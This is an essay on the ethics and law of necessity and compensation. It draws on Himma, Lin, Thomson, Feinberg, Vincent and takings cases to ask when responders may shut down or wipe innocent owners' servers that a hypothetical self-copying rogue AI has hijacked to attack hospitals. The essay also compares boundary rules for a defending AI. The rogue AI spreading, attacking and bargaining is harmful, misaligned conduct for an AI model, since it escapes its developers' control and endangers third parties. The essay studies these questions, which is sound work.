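Courts weigh lives and property differently. In the 1950s an English judge heard a claim against the owners of a tanker whose master had released more than 400 tons of oil in a storm to lighten the ship. The crew had been in danger, and the oil fouled about seven and a half miles of shore. The judge found for the owners and said that human safety "belongs to a different scale of values" from property. He doubted that a court could say whether someone may do £5,000 of damage to a stranger to save £10,000 when only property is at stake.

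Some have been willing to compare the value of the property destroyed with the value of the property saved. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court let Virginia cut down a landowner's red cedars, without paying for the trees, because they carried a disease that could spread to apple orchards within two miles. The landowner had done nothing wrong, and according to Cohan the trees were worth somewhat less than the damage they would have done. Infected trees are a good parallel to hijacked servers, but Virginia's legislature had already decided to protect apple trees at the expense of cedars. A responder who disables a server has no such decision to rely on.

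Whether necessity justifies an intrusion also depends on privacy. A comment in the *Restatement* says that somebody may reasonably break a fence to save his dog from drowning in a neighbour's pond, but not break into the neighbour's house to free the dog from temporary confinement. Likewise, it takes a greater danger to justify entering a server full of family letters than a router that stores nothing personal.

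Some versions of the defence also require the responder not to have caused the emergency. New York's criminal statute limits it to situations that arise "through no fault of the actor". This could exclude a developer that carelessly let its AI escape. The developer should still respond, just as a man who carelessly starts a fire should still help to put it out.

### Himma's case against entering innocent machines

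The philosopher Kenneth Himma doubts that private victims of hacking can meet these conditions. He begins by using two principles to test the practice of tracing an attack by entering each machine it passed through.

His Defense Principle permits force that is proportionate, necessary to repel an attack or prevent harm from it, and aimed only at those responsible. He interprets it as also allowing force against innocent attackers, such as a man too insane to be responsible for his actions, and he thinks hijacked machines seem to fit this description. But tracing isn't force, since it need not damage anything, and it doesn't repel the attack. Tracing works only while the attack continues, much as tracing a telephone call requires the caller to stay on the line.

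The Necessity Principle applies to bystanders. Himma imagines somebody throwing petrol bombs at a house with a child inside, from the garden of a neighbour who is away on business. The child's mother may run into the garden without permission if that is the only way to stop him. In general, Himma thinks a person may act against an innocent person's right if four things are true:

- The act is reasonably likely to achieve great moral value.
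- What the right protects is worth significantly less.
- There is no other way to achieve this value without acting against the right.
- The person otherwise shows proper respect for the owner's rights.

Himma adds that the person acting must have adequate reason to believe these conditions are met. Anyone who acts without such reason wrongs the owner, even if the conditions are met.

He thinks tracing passes two of the tests. Catching a criminal matters more than a brief digital trespass, just as a security guard may chase a robber across somebody's land, and the police are usually too slow to trace an attack while it lasts. But tracing was unlikely to succeed, because competent attackers worked through several layers of hijacked machines, and each layer sharply reduced the chance of reaching the culprit.

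Himma's other objection concerns consequences. Companies that found strangers in their networks might retaliate against one another, and a trace that ran through government computers in North Korea could worsen relations between two nuclear powers. He admits that these worst cases need not happen, but argues that a private victim can't reliably estimate how likely they are, and so lacks adequate reason to believe that the good outweighs the harm.

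In *Targeting the innocent*, Himma (2004) applies the same reasoning to hacking back, which means counterattacking the machines that an attack comes from. He argues that a victim without special knowledge can't reliably predict the direct or indirect consequences of a counterattack, and therefore can't justify it by the Necessity Principle.

Himma limits these conclusions to private parties in ordinary circumstances, and his verdict on tracing to the technology of the time. He also distinguishes showing that an act is wrong from showing that nobody has adequate grounds for it, though he thinks the victim must in practice hold back either way.

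### From tracing an attack to stopping it

Much of the argument against tracing doesn't apply to disabling the attacking machine. A shutdown is a use of force and repels the attack, so it avoids both of Himma's objections under the Defense Principle. If hijacked machines count as innocent attackers, as he suggests, the principle may even support disabling them. The layers of machines between the victim and the culprit also matter much less, because a responder can stop a server from attacking a hospital without knowing who or what is directing it.

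The argument from unpredictable consequences is stronger for shutdowns than for traces. An unnoticed trace usually leaves the machine working, but a shutdown stops everything running on it, including things the responder doesn't know about.

Testing the deletion command beforehand gives some evidence that it will work without damaging the machines. A responder can install the AI on spare machines, run the command and check that the AI disappears, the other files survive and the machine restarts. The FBI ran similar tests before removing Coreflood. But the results may not hold for kinds of machines that weren't tested. *A Case Study in Ethical Decision Making Regarding Remote Mitigation of Botnets* (Dittrich, Leder and Werner, 2010) discusses a group at the University of Bonn that had found a working way to clean computers infected by the Storm botnet, but had not yet tested it on every variant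 of Windows. Testing would be harder still if copies of a rogue AI installed themselves in different ways.

Laboratory tests cannot show what a stranger's machine is used for. Dittrich and colleagues list crashed patient-care systems among the possible results of cleaning other people's computers. Their concern was reasonable, because the Conficker worm had infected critical medical equipment in American hospitals and more than 800 computers in hospitals in Sheffield. Tests also cannot show how the AI, or a foreign government, will react. A responder can reduce these risks by cleaning a few consenting owners' machines first and then proceeding in batches, though this gives the AI more time to spread.

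One can reasonably demand only so much certainty about the consequences of intervening. Himma rightly allows the mother to run into her neighbour's garden even though she can't predict everything that will follow. Doing nothing also has consequences, and when an AI keeps copying itself, they may be easier to predict than those of a shutdown. Dittrich and colleagues similarly argue in favour of cleaning machines because the harm grows the longer a machine stays infected. They also note that antivirus programs do mostly good, even though they have crashed computers.

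The burden of proof fairly falls on the responder, who is damaging somebody's property, but a careful responder should be able to meet it. A responder who can't tell what a machine does should at least prefer measures that are easy to undo, such as shutting the machine down rather than wiping it.

### Lin on hijacked computers

In *Ethics of Hacking Back*, Lin (2016) is more open to private action. He examines arguments from the rule of law, self-defence, attribution, escalation, public health and practical effects. He declines to take a side, but spends more time on the case for hacking back because others had neglected it.

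Critics of hacking back often say that victims must first find out who is responsible. Lin replies that police may use force against someone coerced into an armed robbery without first establishing guilt, because the person is a threat at that moment. He admits that the comparison is weaker if the computer attack is already over by the time the victim responds, as it may be, since this is like a robbery in which the robber has fled. This weakness is less serious when a rogue AI is still attacking from the machine.

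Lin's public-health argument would permit action against every infected machine, including those that haven't attacked the responder. Lin reasons that botnets spread like infections, so pushing a security patch onto an infected computer resembles treating or quarantining a contagious patient. He adds that careless owners may be partly to blame.

A patch that damages an infected computer can do real harm, because the family's server still holds its photographs and a clinic may have no other copy of its appointments. Lin gives this too little weight in calling the harm debatable on the ground that nobody should be using a compromised machine anyway. The comparison with medicine favours caution, because doctors examine patients before treating them and people in quarantine are still fed.

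Lin concludes that hacking back could be permissible as a stop-gap until the authorities are better at identifying and prosecuting attackers. Even if so, Himma's question about what the victim can know remains, because police delays don't give a private company any more information about a stranger's server.

### Ten thousand machines

An invented example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a rogue AI has hijacked 10,000 machines and will cause an expected $60 million of harm to other people if nobody acts. A responder can apply one of three measures to all the machines. For each measure, the table shows the total of the owners' losses and the remaining harm to other people.

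| Measure | Share of harm stopped | Loss per machine | Harm left | Owners' total loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0% | $0 | $60 million | $0 | $60 million |
| Blocking traffic | 60% | $20 | $24 million | $0.2 million | $24.2 million |
| Deleting the intruder | 85% | $5 | $9 million | $0.05 million | $9.05 million |
| Wiping storage | 95% | $900 | $3 million | $9 million | $12 million |

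Compared with doing nothing, wiping the machines prevents $57 million of harm and costs their owners $9 million. A responder who considered only these two options could accurately say that the benefit was more than six times the damage.

Wiping fails the condition about gentler measures once deletion is available, because it prevents $6 million more harm than deletion but costs the owners $8.95 million more. This condition has to be separate from proportionality because a measure can do far more good than harm and still be unnecessary.

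Wiping becomes better than deletion only when the expected harm exceeds $89.5 million. If H is the expected harm in millions of dollars, wiping gives a sum of 0.05H + 9 and deletion gives 0.15H + 0.05, and the two are equal when H is 89.5. Himma's principle sets a higher threshold because it requires the good to be significantly greater than the loss. If that means at least twice as great, wiping must prevent at least $17.9 million more harm than deletion, which requires an expected harm of at least $179 million.

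The responder could also delete first and then wipe only where deletion fails. Suppose the harm is spread evenly over the machines, deletion fails on 1,500 of them, and wiping then works on 1,000 of those. The remaining 500 machines would cause $3 million of harm, and the owners would lose $0.05 million from the deletions and $1.35 million from the wipes. The total is $4.4 million, less than half the total for any single measure. This leaves out the harm the AI does while the responder checks which deletions worked, which could cancel out the saving if the AI spreads quickly.

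The figures also help with Himma's worry about prediction. Suppose an untested deletion command might erase every disk it touches, adding $9 million in costs, while still stopping 85% of the harm. Deletion would still be better than wiping if the chance of that happening were below about one in three. The responder doesn't need a precise estimate, only good reason to think the risk is lower than that. But this reasoning works only because $900 is a fair measure of what an owner loses when a disk is erased.

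### Three clinics

Now suppose that three of the 10,000 machines hold the prescriptions of small clinics, and that wiping each one has a 2% chance of killing a patient through a missed or wrong dose. An economist might value a life at $10 million and so add $600,000 to the cost of wiping. At an expected harm of $200 million, wiping would still be better than deletion by more than $9 million, so by this calculation the responder should wipe all the machines, including the clinics'.

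The responder would then be accepting a nearly 6% chance of a death to save other people's money. If lives and property belong on different scales, as the English judge thought, saving a large sum doesn't by itself justify that risk.

A responder who knows which machines belong to the clinics can leave them out of the wipe. In the original example, each machine accounts for $6,000 of the expected harm, so wiping the clinics' three machines would prevent only about $17,000 of harm. The AI could spread again from those three, so the responder should telephone the clinics at once, which is easy with three calls to make rather than 10,000.

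The case is harder if the responder knows that a few of the 10,000 machines probably belong to clinics but not which ones. Wiping any one of them then carries a small risk to life, and Himma's objection applies fully to wiping them all. Deletion is safer, but a faulty command could still crash a clinic's system. If the AI is attacking hospitals, however, lives are at risk either way, and a small risk to three clinics' patients could be worth taking to remove a large risk to many others.

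### Adding up other people's losses

Even when only money is at stake, a total doesn't show who loses it. The owners' $9 million loss from wiping could be $900 each, or it could be nothing for 9,900 owners with good backups and $90,000 each for 100 small businesses without any. The table would be the same in both cases, though in the second some of the businesses might never reopen.

The harm on the other side could also be 600 companies losing $100,000 each, or 60 million people losing a dollar each. Few people would think it right to ruin a stranger's business to save any number of people a dollar each. Nozick objected to weighing one person's loss against other people's gains, because no single larger person suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. The dollars other people save don't compensate the business owner unless somebody gives them to her.

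The totals matter, because otherwise an attack that ruined a thousand companies would count no more than an attack that ruined one. But a responder can also compare each owner's loss with the harm caused by that owner's machine. Wiping an average machine prevents $5,700 of harm. An owner with backups has little reason to object, but a business that loses $90,000 bears nearly sixteen times the harm prevented. Even the lenient German rule for dangerous things would probably not allow that, no matter how favourable the total for all 10,000 machines was.

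## Whether a justified crossing is still a crossing

Suppose a rogue AI is attacking a hospital from a family's home server. Nobody can reach the family, and nothing gentler than a shutdown would stop the attack, so a responder turns the server off. The shutdown passes every test of necessity and the responder acted rightly, but that doesn't settle whether they infringed the family's rights.

Some philosophers would say that the family had a right against strangers turning off its server, but that the responder had a good enough reason to override it. Others would say that the right never covered this kind of emergency, so the responder didn't override it at all. Both views permit the responder to turn off the server, but they differ on how the responder should treat the family afterwards and on what it would mean to give an AI system the rule "respect boundaries".

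### A drug in a locked box and a cabin in a blizzard

The view that the family's right survives depends on a distinction between infringing a right and violating it, which Christie traces to a lecture Thomson gave in 1976. Thomson defined the two terms a year later in *Some Ruminations on Rights*. If you have a right that something not happen, anyone who makes it happen infringes your right, and they violate it only if they act wrongly in doing so.

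In Thomson's example, a child will soon die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch, and you are out of town. Thomson thinks that rescuers who break open the box and give the child the drug infringe your rights over the box and the drug, but don't violate them.

Thomson considers two ways to deny this. The first is that the rescuers act wrongly and merely have an excuse. But excuses come from things like panic, ignorance or provocation, and the rescuers could break the box calmly after weighing everything that matters. The second is that your right to the drug never covered cases where a child needs it to live. Thomson replies that the rescuers will have to offer you at least part of what the box and the drug cost, and asks why they would have to if you had no right that they leave your things alone.

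Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, borrowed the distinction and gave its most famous example. A backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard finds a locked cabin, boarded up for the winter. He smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the backpacker is surely justified but has infringed the owner's clear rights. It would be natural for him to thank the owner and express regret, and almost everyone would agree that he owes compensation.

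In Thomson's next version of the case, the rescuers telephone you and you refuse. She thinks they may still take the drug if you care little about it. If saving a life required snapping a toothpick on your desk, they could snap it even if you refused. But if the box and the drug are immensely valuable to you, and your reasons aren't morally suspect, she thinks the rescuers must leave them alone. Many readers will find that hard to accept when a child is dying. She argues that a right is stronger the more its holder values what it protects. The owners of two servers of the same make could then have rights of very different strength, if one server runs a game and the other holds the only pictures of somebody's dead mother.

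### Rights with the exceptions built in

In 1995 Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, turned Feinberg's case into a puzzle. Each of these claims looks true, but they can't all be:

1. The cabin owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without the owner's permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without permission.
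4. But it is permissible for the hiker to use it without permission.

Shafer-Landau gives up the first claim. On his view, the owner has a right that others keep out except in certain emergencies, and the blizzard is one of them. Philosophers call this specificationism, because a full statement of a right specifies its exceptions. Once the exceptions are included, the right is absolute, meaning nobody may ever act against it. Another version treats the exception as a condition on having the right at all. Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, describes it as the view that the owner has a claim against the hiker only if the hiker's survival doesn't depend on using the cabin.

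People who think the hiker infringes a right have to reject a different step in the argument, and Shafer-Landau complains that they have never said which. Feinberg comes close to saying when he accepts that if someone may justifiably infringe a right, then someone may sometimes justifiably fail to do their duty. That denies the link between the second claim and the third. Shafer-Landau replies that a full duty not to do something just means that doing it is forbidden. He may use the word that way, but people do say things like "I had a duty to be at the meeting, and I was right to miss it to take a friend to hospital".

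In *Lost in Moral Space*, Oberdiek (2004) attacked the distinction between infringing a right and violating one, arguing that Thomson's reasons for it fail. Andrew Botterell defended the distinction, and Oberdiek replied that he was unconvinced. As Oberdiek describes specificationism, we can say what right somebody has only after considering all the reasons for and against the act.

Thomson's main objection to specificationism applies to this description. If we have to decide whether the responder may shut down the server before we can describe the family's right, we can't use the right to explain why the responder may or may not do it. Shafer-Landau replies that the exceptions could be few and general, so that we could state the right in advance and then check whether one applies. He adds that Thomson has to do the same weighing to know when a right gives way. He is right about that, and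 neither side can settle the case just by listing the rights involved.

Feinberg complains instead that nobody has ever written out a full right of this kind. He thinks the right to life alone would take a book, and that its readers would split into "a hundred quarreling sects". Shafer-Landau accepts that we may never know all the exceptions, but thinks we can know most of a right without knowing all of it.

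It also seems odd that the cabin owner, who bought the cabin lawfully and harmed nobody, should lose a right because a stranger got lost. Shafer-Landau answers that the owner loses no right, because his right was always narrower than he thought. His bad luck is that the exception applies to his cabin. A family whose server a rogue AI happened to pick would be in the same position. Soriano's *Resolving Conflicts of Rights* has since defended Thomson's side.

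### The argument from compensation

The strongest evidence that the right survives is the money. Put as an argument:

1. The hiker owes the cabin owner for the window, the food and the furniture.
2. One person owes another a debt of this kind only if they have infringed a right of the other's.
3. So the hiker infringed a right of the owner's.
4. Nobody can infringe a right that doesn't exist at the time.
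5. So the owner's right survived the blizzard.

Christie denies the first premise because he doesn't think that anyone who destroys property to save a life has to pay for it. He may well be right about American law, but this is less appealing as a moral view. The hiker chose to burn the chairs, whereas if a tree had fallen on the cabin, the owner would deserve sympathy and perhaps some help from the neighbours.

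Shafer-Landau doesn't find the first premise clearly true either, and cites a 1984 article by the philosopher Phillip Montague, but he grants the premise for the sake of argument. Peter Westen and Davis (1985, *Rights, permission, and compensation*) replied to Montague, who answered them both.

The second premise is more doubtful. Shafer-Landau's counterexample is a driver who fills up at a petrol station and owes the station money but has infringed nobody's rights. It isn't a very good one, because the station was offering to sell and the cabin owner wasn't, so the two debts are arguably of different kinds. *Explaining Compensatory Duties* (2010) provides a better one by deriving such debts from a single duty either not to harm or to compensate for the harm. On this view, somebody who harms and then compensates has done their whole duty and infringed no right.

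The philosopher Gerald Gaus proposes something similar for property. On his reading of the cabin case, given in *Gerald Gaus contra David Schmidtz* (2020), the emergency turns the owner's right to keep people out into a right to payment from whoever comes in. *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013) rejects this reading and holds that the hiker owes amends, which would make no sense if entering had not wronged the owner. But the two sides disagree precisely about whether the payment is amends or simply the price of an emergency stay.

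Fairness alone might also explain the debt. The hiker sheltered in the cabin for three days and left the owner with a broken window. It would be unfair for the owner to bear the whole cost, whatever rights he had.

Thomson half conceded this in 1977. She says the rescuers must pay for the drug because everyone involved should fairly share the burden of saving the child. She therefore thinks they needn't cover your entire loss, only enough that you pay no more than each of them does, and she prefers not to call the payment compensation. But if fair sharing is the reason for paying, the payment is weak evidence of a surviving right, because people could share the cost of saving a child with someone whose rights nobody had infringed.

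Spafford lists Davis among the philosophers who hold that a person who infringes a right takes on a duty to compensate that nobody else has. That exclusive duty is the best reason to resist the appeal to fairness. Fairness explains why the owner shouldn't bear the loss alone, but it doesn't obviously explain why one particular person should pay. The difference hardly matters in the cabin case, because the hiker both broke in and benefited. But a responder who shuts down the family's server to protect a hospital may gain nothing. Fairness would then favor having the hospital pay, or everyone the shutdown protected, whereas if the duty comes from infringing a right, the responder owes the compensation.

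Even if every such debt came from an infringed right, many infringements create no debt. Shafer-Landau imagines someone running across your lawn to save a child drowning next door. If you have a right that people stay off your lawn, the rescuer infringes it but surely owes you nothing. Thomson could reply that the rescuer owes you whatever you lost, which is nothing. That reply is harder to apply to the law. Schauer, in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, points out that the state typically pays people when it takes their land for a road but gives them nothing when it justifiably restricts their speech, although they may lose a great deal from the restriction.

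Spafford supports the point with cases of honest mistake. In one, an unforeseeable computer glitch sends an email from a woman's account giving permission for an act, and the recipient relies on it, causing her significant costs. She never agreed, so the recipient has wronged her, but it seems unfair to make someone so careful pay for everything. Spafford concludes that infringing a right doesn't always create a special duty to compensate. A responder could easily face a similar case, since a rogue AI that can read an owner's mail can probably also send it. But the owner would be as blameless as the responder, and she would bear the costs unless the responder or somebody else paid. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, whose view Spafford criticises, accepts that the careful person must pay.

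The argument from compensation is therefore uncomfortable for specificationists, but they can explain the hiker's case. The simplest explanation of why the hiker owes the owner is that the owner's right survives. Other explanations are available, and the hiker's debt gives philosophers who already believe in specified rights no strong reason to abandon that view.

### Apology, notice and resistance

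A family whose server has been disabled will probably care less about the theory than about whether someone apologises. If the responder infringed the family's right, the responder should apologise, even though they would do the same thing again. Montague thinks specificationists can't explain this, because if the family had no right against the responder's action, there seems to be nothing to regret, explain or apologise for.

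Shafer-Landau replies that the family's interests still count even though they fall short of a right in this case, and that they make the shutdown regrettable. This accounts for regret, since a dentist can be sorry about the pain without having wronged anyone, but it accounts less well for apology. People apologise for what they have done to somebody, and on his view the responder hasn't done anything that the family had a right against. A specificationist responder could honestly write "We are sorry you lost an evening's work", but would have to hesitate over "We are sorry we switched off your server without asking".

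Both views support telling the family what happened. If the responder owes the family compensation, the family needs to know who the responder is. A specificationist can make notice one of the terms of the exception, so that a stranger may shut down a server in an emergency only if they tell the owner soon afterwards. A responder who kept quiet would then have violated the family's right by the shutdown itself. Thomson could avoid that harsher verdict by treating the shutdown as justified and the silence as a separate wrong. Notice also matters in practice, because a family that finds its server off for no apparent reason will turn it back on, which may restart the AI.

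The two views agree that the family may not resist, although one would expect them to differ most about resistance. Suppose the family is at home and keeps plugging the server back in while it attacks a hospital. On the specificationist view, the family has no right to keep the responder out, so it is obstructing somebody who isn't acting against its rights. On the infringement view, the family still has the right but would be wrong to enforce it. *Permissible Right-Infringement* takes this position on the cabin owner, who keeps his right to exclude the hiker but may not exercise it. The Vermont court likewise treated it as wrong for the servant to cast off the Ploofs' boat.

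The difference appears when the family sees a stranger interfering with its server, hears a story about a rogue AI, and can't tell whether the emergency is real. If its right to exclude strangers holds in all circumstances, the family can start from that right, and the stranger has to show why this time is special. If the right has an emergency exception, the family doesn't know whether it has a right to refuse until it knows whether the story is true. A specificationist can say that the family should presume that no exception applies until somebody gives it evidence. That seems right, but the family would then act just as it would if it had Thomson's kind of right.

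### "Respect boundaries" as a rule for an AI system

A person who breaks into a cabin can think about all this afterwards, but an AI system that defends networks might face the decision thousands of times in a night, so somebody has to decide beforehand what its rule about boundaries means. Davidad hopes to build such rules. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees that much of AI safety would follow if people could locate the important boundaries in the world and "somehow protect them". But an AI can protect a boundary by not crossing it or by keeping others out, and these conflict on a hijacked server if the AI has to enter it to remove the attacker.

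**An absolute ban** forbids the AI to cross anyone's boundary without permission, however small the crossing or large the benefit. The ban would be absurd without the exception for permission. In Davidad's example, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour even though the patient wants it removed. Thomson would call the rights behind such a ban infinitely stringent, and her toothpick example shows the problem with them.

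Specificationists also believe in absolute rights, so they could accept the ban. They could still shut down the server, because on their view the family's boundary doesn't cover this case. What the ban forbids therefore depends on how widely the boundaries are drawn. Somebody would have to write down the exceptions for the AI, and Feinberg said nobody had written such a book.

Under a rule of **minimising crossings**, the AI acts so that as few crossings as possible happen, whoever commits them. Political philosophers call a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud a night watchman, and an AI with this rule would play a similar role for boundaries. Davidad's talk of protecting boundaries can suggest this role, but the rules he wants against harming people sound more like limits on the AI's own conduct.

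**Crossing with compensation** lets the AI cross some boundaries if the owner is fully compensated, meaning left no worse off by their own standards. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick gave several reasons why a society shouldn't allow every crossing on these terms. One is that whoever crosses the boundary keeps the entire gain, because full compensation only makes the owner as well off as before. An owner who could refuse would have bargained for a share. For example, a company short of computing power could take over a university's graphics processors for a week and pay for the inconvenience, which would be far less than the university would have charged.

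Nozick's other main reason is fear. People who know that somebody may break their arm are afraid, even if they know they will be compensated. Those who are afraid but never attacked get no compensation, since no particular attacker caused their fear. Some losses, above all death, cannot be compensated. Nozick was more willing to allow compensated crossings when people wouldn't dread them and when getting agreement beforehand would be impossible or too expensive, for example because nobody can find the owner in time.

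The table shows how the three rules apply to the family's server. The server always counts as inside the family's boundary, each break-in, shutdown or wipe counts as one crossing, and the compensation rule includes Nozick's limits.

| Situation | Absolute ban | Fewest crossings | Crossing with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family agrees to a shutdown | Shut down | Shut down | Shut down |
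| Nobody can reach the family, and the rogue AI is about to break into two other homes' servers | Leave running | Shut down | Shut down, tell the family and see that it is paid |
| The danger is the same, but the family answers and refuses | Leave running | Shut down | Leave running |
| Nobody can reach the family, and only a wipe would work, destroying the sole copies of its photographs | Leave running | Wipe | Probably leave running, since money can't replace them |
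| The rogue AI offers to spare two other homes' servers if the responder wipes this one | Don't wipe | Wipe | Don't wipe |

The rules agree only when the family consents. The second row is the most favourable to the compensation rule, because the family loses little, nobody can ask them in time, and few people would fear losing a server for an evening if they were compensated. Shutting the server down is harder to justify in the third row, because the family has been reached and has refused, so Nozick's allowance for unreachable owners no longer applies. To do so, an AI would need a separate rule about defence, based on the point that owning a server doesn't include a right to attack people with it. Nozick also left open whether rights might give way to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror", which could matter if the server were attacking a power grid.

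### Why counting crossings becomes ordinary consequentialism

In the last row, the rogue AI can get a defender that minimises crossings to cross a boundary for it by threatening to cross more itself. Thomson credits Nozick with seeing that this problem can't be fixed within this kind of theory. A utilitarian who wants to take rights seriously might count each infringement as a bad outcome, along with pain and death. Nozick called this sort of theory a "utilitarianism of rights". It handles simple cases, such as giving Alfred an aspirin that belongs to Bert. But if a villain will kill five people unless you kill Charles, the theory tells you to kill Charles because five infringements are worse than one, and Thomson thinks you surely may not.

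The count also needs weights. If wiping a machine and carefully deleting the malware each count as one crossing, the count gives the AI no reason to prefer the deletion. The obvious weight is how much a crossing matters to the person whose boundary is crossed, which is close to how Thomson measures the strength of a right. But an AI that adds up how much each crossing matters to everyone affected is mostly adding up harms.

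Minimising crossings still differs from ordinary consequentialism in ignoring harms that don't come from anyone crossing a boundary, but this is no advantage. In the hiker's case, the blizzard isn't a person and crosses nobody's boundary. If she breaks in there is one crossing, and if she freezes on the doorstep there are none, so a strict minimiser would have her freeze. The absolute ban would too, and only the compensation rule lets her in. A minimiser could avoid this result by also counting deaths from cold, and then from illness and hunger, but that would make it an ordinary consequentialist. People who want to build boundaries into AI have met the same worry when discussing whether it would have been right to kill Hitler in 1940. If they say yes because it would have reduced the total number of crossings, they come very close to the utilitarianism they had hoped to avoid.

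If crossings are bad, it seems strange to forbid one that would prevent five. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Bruns (2021), in a doctoral thesis, answers that these theories give priority to people's moral standing over what might happen to them. On that account, a rule that lets an AI wipe any server whenever doing so would have better results overall lowers the standing of every owner, even those whose servers are never touched, because each may keep a server only as long as wiping it wouldn't have better results.

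In practice, an AI that minimises crossings has to predict what everyone else will do, and a wrong prediction could lead it to shut down thousands of innocent people's machines before anyone noticed. An AI under an absolute ban only has to know what it is doing, so it does less damage when it is mistaken about the facts, but it does nothing to stop a hijacked server from attacking a hospital. The compensation rule falls in between. The AI can still be wrong, but it has to tell each owner what it did, and owners of healthy servers will complain. Somebody also has to fund the compensation, since an AI system doesn't usually have money of its own.

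## Who owes the owner compensation, and how much

Who should pay the owner of a wiped server depends on why the owner should be paid. Lawyers and philosophers usually start with a case about a ship that damaged a dock.

### The ship and the dock

On 27 November 1905, the steamship Reynolds was unloading in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By the time unloading finished, at about ten at night, the wind had reached 50 miles an hour and no tug would come for the ship. The crew kept it tied to the dock and replaced ropes as they wore through, sometimes with thicker ones. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage to the dock. In *Vincent et al. v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had shown good seamanship but made the shipowner pay for the damage.

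The court said the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock. But this crew had deliberately held the ship there and so "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". The judges compared this to taking a valuable cable lying on the dock, whose owner could recover its value however badly the crew needed it.

Some lawyers explain the result as unjust enrichment, in which the shipowner saved his ship at the dock owner's expense and had to make that good. Others see it as strict liability, meaning that someone who deliberately damages another person's property pays for it even if they did nothing wrong. The law professor Francis Bohlen called the crew's position an "incomplete privilege" in 1926. As Sussmann (1967) explains in *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation*, necessity stops the owner from resisting and excuses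 a harmless entry, but whoever relies on it still pays for material damage. This is a clear statement of the rule but not a reason for ending the privilege where the damage begins.

In Sussmann's example, somebody does $5,000 of damage to another person's property to save their own, which is worth $15,000. He thinks the average reasonable person would expect them to pay for the damage. The explanations agree about a responder who does the same to a clean server, but they differ on two variations of that case.

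| What the responder achieves | Unjust enrichment | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Saves their own server | The responder pays | The responder pays |
| Tries to save it and fails | Nobody pays, because nobody gained | The responder pays |
| Saves a hospital's server | The hospital pays | The responder pays |

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* adopted incomplete privilege, and its rule leads to the same results as strict liability. *Vincent* can't settle whether the person who caused the damage or the person who benefited from it owes compensation, because the shipowner did both.

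Christie thinks later writers have built far too much on the case. No life was at stake, since one witness thought the worst that could happen was that the ship would go aground on a muddy bank. Two judges dissented, arguing that this was storm damage and that replacing worn ropes shouldn't change who pays for it. They understood the majority to accept that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held. The ruling is a narrow basis for a general duty to pay because it depends on the ropes having been replaced.

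A Canadian court declined to follow *Vincent* in the 1960s, after the ship Sir John Crosbie crushed part of a wharf in Newfoundland during a storm. The parties agreed repairs would cost $6,500, but the wharf owner recovered nothing. According to Sussmann, the court found that the wharf owner had never claimed the crew deliberately sacrificed the wharf, and added that it was inclined to agree with the *Vincent* dissenters anyway. Dumont's *The Doctrine of Incomplete Privilege* (1967) calls the facts of the two cases virtually identical.

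When lives are at stake, the older cases weigh against compensation. In *Mouse's Case* (1609), the court held that a passenger on a sinking Thames ferry owed nothing for throwing another passenger's goods overboard. If the ferryman had overloaded the boat, the owner of the goods could claim from him, but if the danger came from a storm, the owner bore the loss. Christie supports this rule, arguing that if pilots had to pay for what they destroyed, a pilot making a forced landing might choose a rocky field over a smooth one planted with expensive flowers. That is a good reason not to charge the pilot, but it doesn't show that the owner of the flowers should pay for the safety of everyone on board.

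*Vincent* also gives little help to the owner of a hijacked machine, because the court expressly distinguished the case from one in which the plaintiff's own property threatens life or property and somebody has to destroy it. The owner of a clean server that a responder commandeers can rely on *Vincent*, but a family whose server is attacking a hospital can't. American law therefore treats that family roughly as the German rule for dangerous things does.

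### When the state does the damage

When a responder acts to avert a public disaster, the common law usually denies the owner compensation. Courts have applied this rule even to large-scale, deliberate destruction. In December 1941, as the Japanese army approached Manila, American soldiers blew up several oil companies' terminals to prevent the enemy from using them. The US government later paid for the companies' fuel and transport equipment, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled, with two justices dissenting, that the government didn't have to pay for them. In 1964 Britain's House of Lords ruled that the Crown owed compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in Burma, but Parliament passed a law the following year to reverse the result.

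A hijacked server is more like infected property than like an oil terminal. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the owners of diseased cedars received $100 towards the cost of felling them and could keep the timber. They got nothing for the loss of the standing trees, although the felling benefited neighbours who owned apple orchards. Christie also cites an 1874 case from Maine in which the authorities didn't have to pay for wallpaper they had destroyed in the homes of smallpox patients. But in 1901 a Quebec court applying civil law made the city pay for a house it had demolished to stop a fire.

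The nearest modern parallel to disabling a hijacked machine is police wrecking a house to remove a fugitive who has taken it over. In both cases, the owner is innocent.

Minneapolis police used tear gas and stun grenades against a suspect hiding in Harriet Wegner's house. She estimated the damage at $71,000, and her insurer paid only part of it. In *Wegner v. Milwaukee Mutual* (1991), Minnesota's highest court held that the city had to compensate her because the state constitution covers property the government damages as well as property it takes.

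Police in Colorado spent 19 hours trying to remove a suspected shoplifter from the Lech family's house, and damaged it so badly that the family had it demolished. The city offered $5,000. In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the US Constitution required no payment, because the police had been enforcing the law, not acquiring property for public use.

Courts have now ruled both for and against compensation in Vicki Baker's case. In July 2020 a fugitive took a 15-year-old girl into Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. He released the girl but told police he would shoot it out with them. They used explosives, armoured vehicles and toxic gas before a drone showed that he had killed himself. The operation wrecked the house, left Baker's dog blind and deaf, and ruined nearly all her belongings. Nobody disputes that the police acted properly. Baker's insurer wouldn't cover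 damage by the police, and the city refused to pay.

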